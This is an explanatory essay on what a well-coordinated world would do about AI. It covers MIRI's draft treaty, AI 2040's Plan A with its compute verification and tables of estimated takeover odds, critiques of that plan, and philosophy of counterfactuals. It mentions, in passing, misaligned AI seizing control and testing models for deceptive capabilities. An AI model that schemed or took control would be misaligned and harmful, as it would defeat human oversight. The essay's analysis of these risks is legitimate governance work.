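# What a well-coordinated world would do about AI, and how far that can guide decisions now

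## What does it mean to ask what a well-coordinated world would do about AI?

People who work on the safety and governance of advanced AI often imagine a world where governments and companies cooperate competently, nobody races to build AI, and the people in charge can take the time they need. They work out how that world would handle AI, then compare the answer with what is actually happening or try to draw advice from it. In conversation, people often shorten this reasoning to a remark like "a sane civilization would not be doing this".

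An early written version of this question is *Coordinative AI development hypothetical*, a December 2015 entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose pages the forum LessWrong now hosts. Its two editors were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of AI, and a user listed only as alexei. They ask the reader to suppose "an effective world government with effective monitoring of all computers", or any other imaginary reason why rogue AI projects would not be a problem, and then ask what the ideal path of research would look like.

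The entry addresses a narrow part of a larger puzzle that Arbital called the value achievement dilemma, which is roughly how humanity gets from its present position to a good long-run outcome. It simplifies one route through that puzzle, in which developers build an AI from algorithms they understand and do not let it rewrite itself. The supposition of a well-coordinated world removes rivals and time pressure but leaves the technical problem, since a government that can see into every computer may still not know how to make a powerful AI safe. Yudkowsky and alexei meant the simplification mainly to help research, for instance by flagging safety shortcuts that people take only because they are short of time. People now also use the supposition in policy arguments, to ask what governments and companies would do as well as what researchers would study.

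A claim about what a well-coordinated world would do about AI is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something untrue were true. The "if" part is called the antecedent, and here it is usually "if the world were well coordinated". Counterfactuals differ from ordinary conditionals about things that may still happen, such as "If Washington and Beijing sign a treaty next year, chipmakers will lose sales". We can wait to see whether the treaty is signed and sales fall, but we can't observe what a world government would have done.

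People who discuss what a well-coordinated world would do about AI seldom specify how much coordination they are assuming. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a pause in AI development if others would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Two articles describe that condition differently. In Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, it is that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause, which would still allow a government to start its own project. In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, it is that every company and every country joins in, which would leave nobody to start one.

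### Adequate institutions

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) offers a more exact idea than the loose phrase "well coordinated". It starts from the economics of markets, where a share price is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict its average movement. Some markets are inefficient in this sense but still offer the observer no way to profit. Houses in a boom town may be plainly overpriced, but nobody can bet against a particular house, so people who recognize this can only decline to buy.

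Adequacy is a further property, which a society has if it has already taken the easy opportunities to do good. In Yudkowsky's example, part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives for that little money. Adequacy is therefore measured in two units, one for the resources used and one for the good they produce. This matters for arguments about AI. Every real society falls short of a clever enough imaginary one, so calling a whole civilization inadequate without specifying units tells us very little.

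How can competent people leave such opportunities lying there? Take the classified-ads site Craigslist, which in Yudkowsky's telling gives buyers and sellers no way to rate one another. Suppose a rival site opens with ratings, and suppose everyone agrees that it is better. The first seller to move there finds no buyers, and the first buyer finds nothing for sale. So each of them stays on the old site, and each is right to stay as long as the others do. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which everyone is making their best move given the moves of everyone else. Explaining the merits of ratings to these people would achieve nothing, because they already agree. They would all gain by moving on the same day, and no one of them can arrange that. (Craigslist had once faced the same obstacle, and got past it by concentrating its marketing on San Francisco until buyers and sellers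 there arrived together.)

One well-placed person can often fix a system that is broken in one place, but a system broken in two places is harder to fix. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who seek citations and funders who seek prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither reward does not get done, because an altruistic researcher cannot get the money for it and an altruistic funder cannot find a qualified researcher. A cautious AI company is in a similar position when its government will not restrain its competitors, as is a cautious government that faces a rival abroad.

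For AI, adequate institutions are those that can notice a serious danger, agree on a response and carry it out, even when private incentives discourage it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since many existing institutions already respond well to dangers when private incentives favor it.

Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost anything is inadequate. Someone who says the world's response to AI is inadequate should therefore be able to name the measure the world is failing to take and the obstacle that keeps people from taking it.

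### Three claims in the same words

"A well-coordinated world would slow down" can be a criticism of present conduct, a plan to aim for, or, if one is a little optimistic about where the world is heading, a forecast. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a clear example of criticism that also applies to itself. In the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character, it states that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to the moral status of AI systems. Supporting this criticism requires showing that people acting together could have taken a different course, and defending the values that make that course better. An opponent might reply that delay would lead to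 deaths that AI-driven medicine could prevent. Pointing out that cooperation is politically impossible would not answer the criticism, because the lack of cooperation is what is being criticized. The criticism also doesn't settle whether Anthropic should stop. The company calls its strategy a bet that taking part in AI development and trying to shape it is better than abstaining, and someone could accept the criticism and think the bet is a bad one.

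*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI, proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

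Such a plan needs evidence that it would work if states adopted it, that its downsides are tolerable, and that there is a way to reach it from here. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if implemented today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they judge racing to be worse. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist, and offer the treaty as an "end goal" with a staged version that builds up to it.

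A forecast needs evidence about what particular people are likely to do. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published in September 2026, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Two months later, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails", while China's record of their meeting added little detail. If the guardrails lead to actual cooperation, that would fit the narrower possibility Campbell saw. A forecast also needs a defined event and a deadline so that it can be scored. Forecasters on Metaculus, for example, put the chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 at 39.9 percent. The merits of a restriction affect such a probability only to the extent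 that they influence the people who would have to impose it.

The same proposal can do well as a plan and badly as a forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* labels its Plan A, a verified US-China slowdown, "a recommendation, not a prediction". Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040*'s individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They can recommend it without expecting it to happen, but the claim that a proposal would be best is hardly evidence that it will happen. If the proposal is used to criticise the world for falling short of it, saying that it will never happen does not answer the criticism. Low odds do count against it as a plan, and how much they count depends on what else the same effort could achieve.

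### What the hypothetical supposes

The world of the Arbital entry has at least four things that the present one lacks, or has only in fragments.

A well-coordinated world has shared information. If the authorities monitor all computers, they know who is training what while the training is happening. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a more limited approach, which Hassabis proposed in July 2026. Leading companies would at first voluntarily share their models with an American standards body up to 30 days before release, so that it could test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The body would gain real knowledge, but only after a company had finished most of the work and could already be using the model internally.

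The imaginary government can also stop a project. Under the Hassabis proposal, passing the tests could later become a condition for deploying a model in the American market, whatever its country of origin. Semafor adds that if the tests uncovered major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. Exclusion from a large market is a strong sanction against a company that wants customers there, but a military programme or a company content to sell elsewhere could carry on. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, and that under a US-China agreement without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up after perhaps a couple of years.

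The hypothetical assumes that verification, the technical and legal means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, is already in place. Much of the MIRI draft is about how to provide it. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would have to find the world's existing AI chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips at first, because the tamper-resistant devices that might replace inspectors still need development.

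Another part of coordination is trust that others will comply. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries' race risks driving humanity "off a cliff". Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is less troubled by the distrust. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense for either side only when it is confident enough that the other is bound too. Shared warning signs with enforceable brakes could supply that confidence where goodwill does not, so verification can partly replace trust.

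How confident each side must be that the other will hold back depends on how much it would gain by racing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual racing 1, and that if only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side that expects the other to hold back with probability p can expect 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Restraint is better when p is above one half, so inspections that raise p above that level solve the problem. If racing alone is instead worth 4, racing yields 3p + 1, which is more than 3p for every value of p. This second case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which confidence in the other side does not help, and someone has to penalise the side that races or remove the gain from racing alone.

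Transformer describes the heads of the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. But someone who would sincerely pause if all the others did, as Hassabis says he would, is in the first situation, like the users of Craigslist. It is harder to tell which situation better describes Washington and Beijing. In the first, a well-coordinated world mostly needs good information about its own members, while in a prisoner's dilemma it needs something closer to the world government described in the Arbital entry.

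### The trouble with Monday

Suppose the head of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, accepts that a well-coordinated world would slow down and that the present pace is reckless. They must still decide whether to approve the next training run. "If everyone would pause, pausing would be best" justifies pausing only if everyone will pause, and they won't. Refusing the run may still be right, but the reasons would have to come from elsewhere, such as what competitors would do with the lead or a view about which acts are wrong regardless of what others do.

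Hassabis declined to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, on the grounds that only the signatories would have stopped and nobody could monitor the rest. His "I think so" at Davos is consistent with that refusal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed at Davos that a slower pace would be better for the world but, as Transformer reports, thought a deal enforceable on both sides would be very difficult.

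The gap is just as wide for people outside the companies. An official may be convinced that a world authority should license large training runs, but no such authority exists, so the official must decide whether to back a much weaker voluntary testing scheme. A safety researcher who knows what the unhurried research programme would contain must choose between starting on it, which may finish too late, and working on a cruder method that might be ready for the next model.

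Anthropic and MIRI both hold that a wiser world would approach AI very differently. Yet Anthropic trains frontier models, while MIRI's researchers draft treaties that would forbid anyone to train them. They disagree about how likely today's methods are to produce AI that humans can control, and about what a careful company changes by taking part. They could agree on every detail of what a well-coordinated world would do and still disagree about both questions.

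## What does a detailed plan for such a world look like, and how was it received?

MIRI's draft treaty is a set of rules, while *AI 2040: Plan A* is a story about a world in which states obey such rules. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published it in July 2026 as a sequel of sorts to *AI 2027*, its widely read forecast of a race to superintelligence. Six authors describe, year by year from 2027 to 2040, how the United States and China hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. The PDF edition is 90 pages long, according to Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*, and comes with more than a dozen supplements. Thomas Larsen led the work, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, supplied many of the main ideas. The team wrote a story because they think many AI proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail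 how they would succeed.

### The deal, step by step

In the story, Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes an end to the AI race, and China accepts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself, argues that China's leaders have much the same fears as America's and that an enforced tie would suit them because they are behind. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms have to be safe for each side even if the other cheats as much as it can.

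The two governments start with chips, because chips are much harder to hide than software. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, in China or in places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Owners who bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, about $100 million worth, have to declare them first, and analysts go through the buyers' and sellers' declarations. Within a year the governments have accounted for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power. About 1 percent of past sales can't be traced this way, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images help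 trace half of these, and the governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. By the end of 2029 each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. Alexander himself puts the figure at 1.5 percent.

During that first year, nobody is allowed to train a new model. Companies can keep running their existing models while technicians fit the data centres with devices that would reveal any new training. The chips then go into licensed data centres that both countries may audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for these sites would take a year or two to develop. In their summary of a July interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and the monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

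Research restarts in 2030, and companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. They keep private only their customers' conversations and the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. This openness lets rivals and outside experts see when a company is doing something dangerous. It also lets companies that were behind catch up, so that no single firm or state has the most advanced AI to itself.

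The two governments each regulate their own companies, without a world regulator, and raise the permitted level of capability together, at the same rate. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop raising it. Researchers spend the next five years working out, with the help of those systems, how to make more powerful AI trustworthy. A careful climb to superintelligence begins in 2040.

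Alexander's main worry about waiting longer is that the deal would fall apart. Russia suspended its part in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project also estimates that a secret project using the hidden chips might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on so little hardware that no inspector could find it.

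If the deal collapsed, the world would have far more computing power than when the deal began, and a renewed race would go faster. The plan therefore puts new data centres where they would not survive a collapse. China builds its new ones in Canada, where American forces could easily reach them, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese chips, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

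### One wise government

Alexander says America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", but "our rivals still have to behave in believable ways". Kokotajlo similarly told Lawfare in an August interview that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The story therefore assumes that the US government adopts the recommended policy, and the rest is meant as a prediction of what would follow. This assumes far less than the Arbital entry does, because there is no world government and no goodwill between the powers, and China will cheat if it would gain by cheating.

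The plan's suppositions are hard to separate from its predictions. It supposes that America acts wisely from 2029 to 2040, or for three presidential terms. It attributes the political will for this to AI forecasters that voters and politicians learn to trust, so a prediction about technology supports an assumption about politics. But Americans in the plan are not wise or generous about everything. Their government can restrain its own AI industry for a decade but can't persuade voters to share the proceeds evenly with the rest of the world. By 2035 each American adult receives about $1 million a year from fees on computing power and robots, while people elsewhere get an average of $9,000. The plan treats this difference as "a concession to political reality", not as fair.

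### The alternatives and the odds

At the decision point in 2029 the authors also describe the roads not taken. In Plan B the United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety. In Plan C the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed with a small share of resources, at least 1 percent, going to safety. Plan S shuts down frontier development indefinitely. (Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, had used some of the same letters for a different scheme in 2025.)

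Eli Lifland, another author, estimated in a supplement how each plan would turn out if a government or company attempted it starting in early 2029. The table gives these estimates as Hamamoto reports them. A takeover means that misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what people intended, seizes control. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely the plan is to happen.

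| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040's Plan A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: spend the lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
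| Plan D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that AI 2040's Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. If we take the numbers at face value, the chance of a takeover is 47 points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, and 15 points lower under Plan C than under Plan D. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore does about as much to prevent a takeover as moving three points from Plan D to Plan C. So an unlikely plan can be worth some effort, if that effort makes it more likely.

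Lifland gives no such scores for Plan S, although one of the authors, discussing the AI Futures Project announcement, wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". The authors prefer their own plan because they expect a shutdown to collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers a shutdown. In a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

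Other probabilities have circulated, but not all are for the same event. The 3 to 15 percent that Friedman reports is the range in Lifland's supplement. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is broader and so should be more likely. The estimates may also differ partly because of a change of mind. According to Lawfare's introduction to the August interview, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of the plan's chances. In the interview, he called it "really encouraging" that about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for the government to be able to slow AI development.

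Friedman also reports a chance of about 48 percent that the deal collapses or is badly impaired within ten years. This figure applies only once a deal exists, so it isn't comparable to the chance of reaching one.

The estimates give a deal a 48 percent chance of failing but a 72 percent chance of preventing a takeover, so some failed deals must still end without one. Even if every deal that holds prevents a takeover, that accounts for only 52 of the 72 percentage points, and the other 20 have to come from deals that fail. At least 42 percent of failed deals would then end without a takeover, compared with 25 percent under Plan D. The two estimates may come from different people with different views, but anyone who holds both must think that even a deal that breaks down is much better than none.

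Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan goes ahead, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". In the supplement, the authors' individual estimates of a takeover under the plan are higher, ranging from 19 to 30 percent. Both can be right if some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe. Otherwise, Kokotajlo had become more hopeful about the plan than any of the authors were in the supplement.

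### Objections to planning by story

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped criticise drafts of the scenario, published a critique called *Selective Optimism*. According to thezvi, Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't tell which parts its authors want and which they included for realism. The handover to AI in 2040 is a good example. Ngo would like a slower one, and thezvi, who mostly defends the scenario, adds that its authors would too. If so, they settled for the date in the title, and readers can't tell that from the story.

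In reply, Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. thezvi replied that anyone who tells a story has to pick one path and mix hope with realism, and that telling no stories would be worse. Ngo had also suggested removing the dates, but thezvi thinks critics would then have complained that there were none.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint in a less friendly spirit. He objected that scenarios of this kind mix description, prediction and recommendation, and that so much detail "can create a false sense of coherence". MKodama and Larsen replied for the AI Futures Project in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which, according to Hamamoto, was angry enough that they later softened it and withdrew two claims. They wished they had separated description, prediction and recommendation better, and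 had written a document called "Plan A Assumptions" partly to clarify this, but they thought the difficulty was inherent in the format. They disputed the charge of false coherence, saying that while writing they often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part of the story, and had to choose between them.

That does test whether the story is consistent, but a consistent story may still be very unlikely. Ngo's and Krier's objection applies to any detailed hypothetical, whatever policy it recommends. A separate list of assumptions seems the right remedy, since it lets a reader accept the account of chip inspections and reject the account of Congress. But the list will only help people who read it, and thezvi observes that most people who discuss the scenario will not even read the main text.

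Krier also opposes big plans drawn up in advance. Governments usually write strategies that leave their options open, and Krier thinks a step-by-step guide to something as large as AI and the economy leaves too little room for trial and error. MKodama and Larsen reply by quoting Eisenhower, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", and by citing the Normandy landings, where the Allies could not have done without a plan even though events soon departed from it. They add that their slowdown would give everyone ten more years for trial and error. A commenter on their reply points out that compulsory openness is itself a very large change to make at the start.

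The comparison with Normandy is limited because the people who planned the landings had an army to carry them out, and the AI Futures Project has no such means of carrying out its plan. If nobody in power adopts the plan, it is useful only if seeing it worked out leads readers to act differently.

### Objections to this deal

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that *AI 2040* contains only half of a deal. It explains how the American and Chinese governments would each see what the other's companies are doing, and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but it offers almost nothing in between. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain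 and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

1a3orn objects that two leaders could shout at each other without any agreement. States sign agreements so they can settle disputes by a narrower procedure, as members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to do. The lack of such a procedure matters more when each side can cripple the other's economy. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows whether missiles are in the air. By contrast, the warning of an AI disaster would be a judgement by experts who disagree, and a government might use it as a pretext or panic.

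Kokotajlo replied that the authors had argued among themselves about how much structure to impose and thought they had chosen well, but would gladly accept a better design. He thought even loose bargaining, with research in the open, would improve on the status quo. That may well be true, but such bargaining gives us little reason to expect the participating states to decide as wisely as they do in the story.

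This objection is mainly to the policy, since someone could in principle add the missing procedure. 1a3orn suspects that the gap is no accident, because any tiebreaker acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. The gap is also a warning to anyone who reasons from a well-coordinated world, because the plan tracks computing power to a thousandth of a percent but leaves the hardest act of coordination to a phone call.

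1a3orn also called the plan's privacy protection "a hope, which is not a plan". Governments would have physical access to nearly all AI traffic, in an economy that runs on AI. The plan reserves some computing power for services that keep no record of what users ask, but the strictest version for consumers is limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection. Nothing in the deal makes either government keep even that promise. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, and that the plan would still work with far more private use. Even with that change, a government could still break its promise.

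Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a further weakness. During the pause, chips accumulate, and so do published algorithms that the participating states have banned. A project that secretly used them could have superintelligence within a week. Destroying data centres would deal with many of the chips but would not remove algorithms that people have already read, which is why the plan would hold back research on algorithms in the first place. The objection is serious for a long pause that lets computing power grow, but it has no bearing on whether imagining a coordinated world is useful.

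China's consent is a more awkward problem, because this part of the story is meant to be realistic. The story can assume a wise American president, but it has to give reasons why Beijing would agree. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. A confident rising power may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument for China's consent would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not see the danger of being a few months behind, though America would then have more reason to want a deal.

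Many critics have a more basic objection, which no improvement to the deal would settle. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noticed that the two camps assume quite different futures. If AI is a normal technology, the controls are a large and dangerous expansion of state power for very little benefit. If superintelligence is likely by 2040, trusting the transition to go well by itself looks at least as naive as the plan. Buterin was unsure which future to expect.

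### The president who makes the call

The plan explains in great detail how two governments could verify a slowdown, but Friedman objects that it assumes the political change that would make them want one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement made the point more concretely, arguing that American politicians may never come to see AI and China as a single problem. The commenter added that if voters are angry enough about AI, a candidate who promises to take over the companies will win more support than one who promises a treaty.

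This criticism fails against the story, because the authors say openly that they are assuming a wise government, but it is a strong objection to the plan. It applies to any plan that assumes the people in charge have already been persuaded. Kokotajlo replied in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that will probably not listen.

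This argument has some merit. Alexander wants people to treat the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask where it is supposed to lead and whether that is as good. AI 2040's postscript similarly asks critics to compare the plan with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy", as Algorism reports. That is reasonable if every plan faces the same politicians, but the story gives Plan A an unusually wise president and Plan D a more ordinary one. Lifland's table is fairer, since its figures are medians over better and worse ways of carrying out each plan. Greenblatt also thinks the plan is unlikely to happen but still worth pushing for, partly because a worse version of it would help.

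None of this explains how a government that won't listen becomes one whose president makes the call. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks it more realistic for serious American regulation to come first, because it would be easier to win at home and China would be more likely to join something America had already begun. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he also expects American regulation to slow China directly, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. In August the project published tentative proposals for regulation that the United States could adopt alone.

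## In what sense are adequate institutions remote from present ones?

An American law on AI seems less remote than a deal with Beijing, which is partly why Kokotajlo now thinks the law should come first. But calling an arrangement "remote" can mean that the world would have to be very different for it to exist, that it would take many steps to reach, that the people involved would probably fail if they tried, or only that it feels far away. An outcome can be remote in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a nuclear war would leave the world very different, but it may take only a single order to start one.

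### Worlds like this one

Philosophers who study counterfactuals usually measure remoteness by similarity. Around 1970 Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes as arguably the most popular account among philosophers. It treats a possible world as a complete way things might have gone. To evaluate "if A were the case, C would be the case", take the worlds where A is true, pick out those most like the actual world, and check whether C is true in all of them. Lewis's more careful version makes the counterfactual true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (If there is no possible world with A, the counterfactual is trivially true.)

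If American companies stopped training frontier models, Chinese companies would plausibly take the lead, because in the closest possible worlds where the American companies stop, China carries on much as it does now. If we add the condition that Beijing also orders a halt, the claim becomes false, because we are now considering more distant worlds. Two people who disagree about what a well-coordinated world would do may therefore both be right, if one of them assumes slightly more coordination than the other.

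Everything now depends on what counts as similar. Lewis at first relied on ordinary overall resemblance, and in 1975 Kit Fine found a case where that goes wrong. Imagine that President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles at Russia. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles resembles ours far more than a world in ruins does, so ordinary resemblance implies that there would have been no war. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters, starting with the most important:

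1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the stretch of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts, even facts that people care about a great deal.

On this ranking, the closest world where Nixon presses the button matches ours until shortly beforehand. Then a small violation of our laws of nature occurs, perhaps in his brain, and events follow those laws from there. A short circuit that stopped the signal would require a second small violation and would only make that world approximately resemble ours afterward, which hardly counts. The ranking therefore gives the correct result that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a war.

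The ranking has its own counterexamples. When you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it sounds right to say "If you had bet, you would have won." But this holds fixed how the coin fell, which is the sort of particular fact that Lewis tells us to neglect. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Morreau (2010) goes further and uses a theorem about voting to argue that there is no unproblematic way to combine many respects of similarity into one overall measure. This is a problem for talk about coordinated worlds, because one such world might share our technology but not our politics, another the reverse, and there may be no fact about which is closer.

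### Coordinated since when?

Suppose the world becomes well coordinated tomorrow. Its history matches ours exactly up to tonight, which fits Lewis's second rule very well. But a great many officials, executives and voters would have to think differently overnight, and their institutions would need different powers. That looks like the big, widespread violation that Lewis ranks as worst. Alternatively, history could split from ours earlier, so that one small change grows into adequate institutions through ordinary causes. By Lewis's ranking, the latest split that would be enough is best, but nobody knows how late that is. A change in 2023 might be enough, or the split might have to come in the 1940s, during the first attempts to put atomic energy under international control. An earlier split leaves less of today's AI industry in the imagined world.

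"If the world were well coordinated" could mean that it always had been, or that it became so tomorrow. If it always had been, there might be no AI race to manage, because governments would have noticed the danger before anyone had much to gain by racing. If it became so tomorrow, it would still have the chips that companies have already sold, those companies and their investors, and two governments with long-standing reasons to distrust each other.

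Philosophers have long noticed this ambiguity. W. V. Quine pointed out that we can say "If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb", or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we bring him up to date. In an example from Frank Jackson that is closer to the problem here, a friend sits on the edge of a roof and then steps safely back. "If your friend had jumped, they would have died" keeps the ground below as it was. But your friend is not suicidal, so it is also reasonable to say that if they had jumped, they would first have put up a net. Philosophers call the second kind of claim backtracking, because it revises the past to explain how the antecedent could have come true. "A well-coordinated world would never have got into this race" is a backtracking claim because it revises the past so that there is no race.

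Some philosophers and computer scientists avoid similarity altogether and use causal models, which make explicit what stays fixed. In a very simple one, rivalry between states prevents coordination, and the lack of coordination causes racing. To suppose that there is coordination, we cut the link from rivalry to coordination, switch coordination on, and work out what follows. The racing stops, but the rivalry remains. The result is the newly coordinated world, which is strange because rivals cooperate for no reason that the model contains. Anyone who wants to use it for planning has to supply the reason, as AI 2040's Plan A does with inspections and threats.

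Advice from an always-coordinated world may be useless in a newly coordinated one. The Arbital entry describes hypothetical developers who build AI from algorithms they understand. A government that had been in control from the start could have insisted on this before anyone trained a large model. Governments that take control tomorrow will find the economy already using powerful models that nobody fully understands, and the rule "don't build what you don't understand" doesn't cover models that already exist. A newly coordinated world may also need policies that an always-coordinated one would not, such as an amnesty for chip smugglers, which would never be needed in a world that had always kept track of its chips.

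MIRI's draft treaty is clearly meant for a newly coordinated world, since so much of it is about finding existing hardware. Anthropic's remark about "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" is easier to read as a claim about a world that had been wiser for some time. Neither reading is a mistake, but people who argue about such claims could avoid confusion by saying when the imagined world became coordinated.

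### The steps from here

A world can be very similar to ours and still be unreachable from it. A city where everyone has moved from Craigslist to a better site is almost exactly like the real city, but no user can make everyone move. Lewis's small violations of natural law don't provide a way to get there, because no one can carry them out. A slightly different pattern of neural firing in a president's brain would be a tiny departure from the actual world, but the president's advisers can't produce it directly.

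We can measure a path by listing, in order, the decisions it requires and who could refuse each one. If a proposal needs five people to agree and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so, it has about a 33 percent chance of getting through. With ten people, the chance is about 11 percent. Political decisions are seldom independent, however. A president's support makes a committee chair's support more likely, so a long path may be easier than it looks. A single step can also be harder than ten others together.

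Institutions can also develop without a series of decisions. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* discusses whether democracy is feasible in Equatorial Guinea. Perhaps it could realistically arise there only if democratic institutions evolved gradually and social norms then sustained them. In that case, nobody would decide to introduce democracy, so there would be no decisions to count. Institutions able to handle AI may arise in the same way, which would make them hard to plan for but not impossible to get.

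### Could they do it if they tried?

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, roughly defines a state of affairs as feasible if we could actually bring it about. "Could" is hard to define, but it can't just mean that the outcome is likely. Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, and Southwood will almost certainly not do a chicken dance in front of the boss, but both are feasible.

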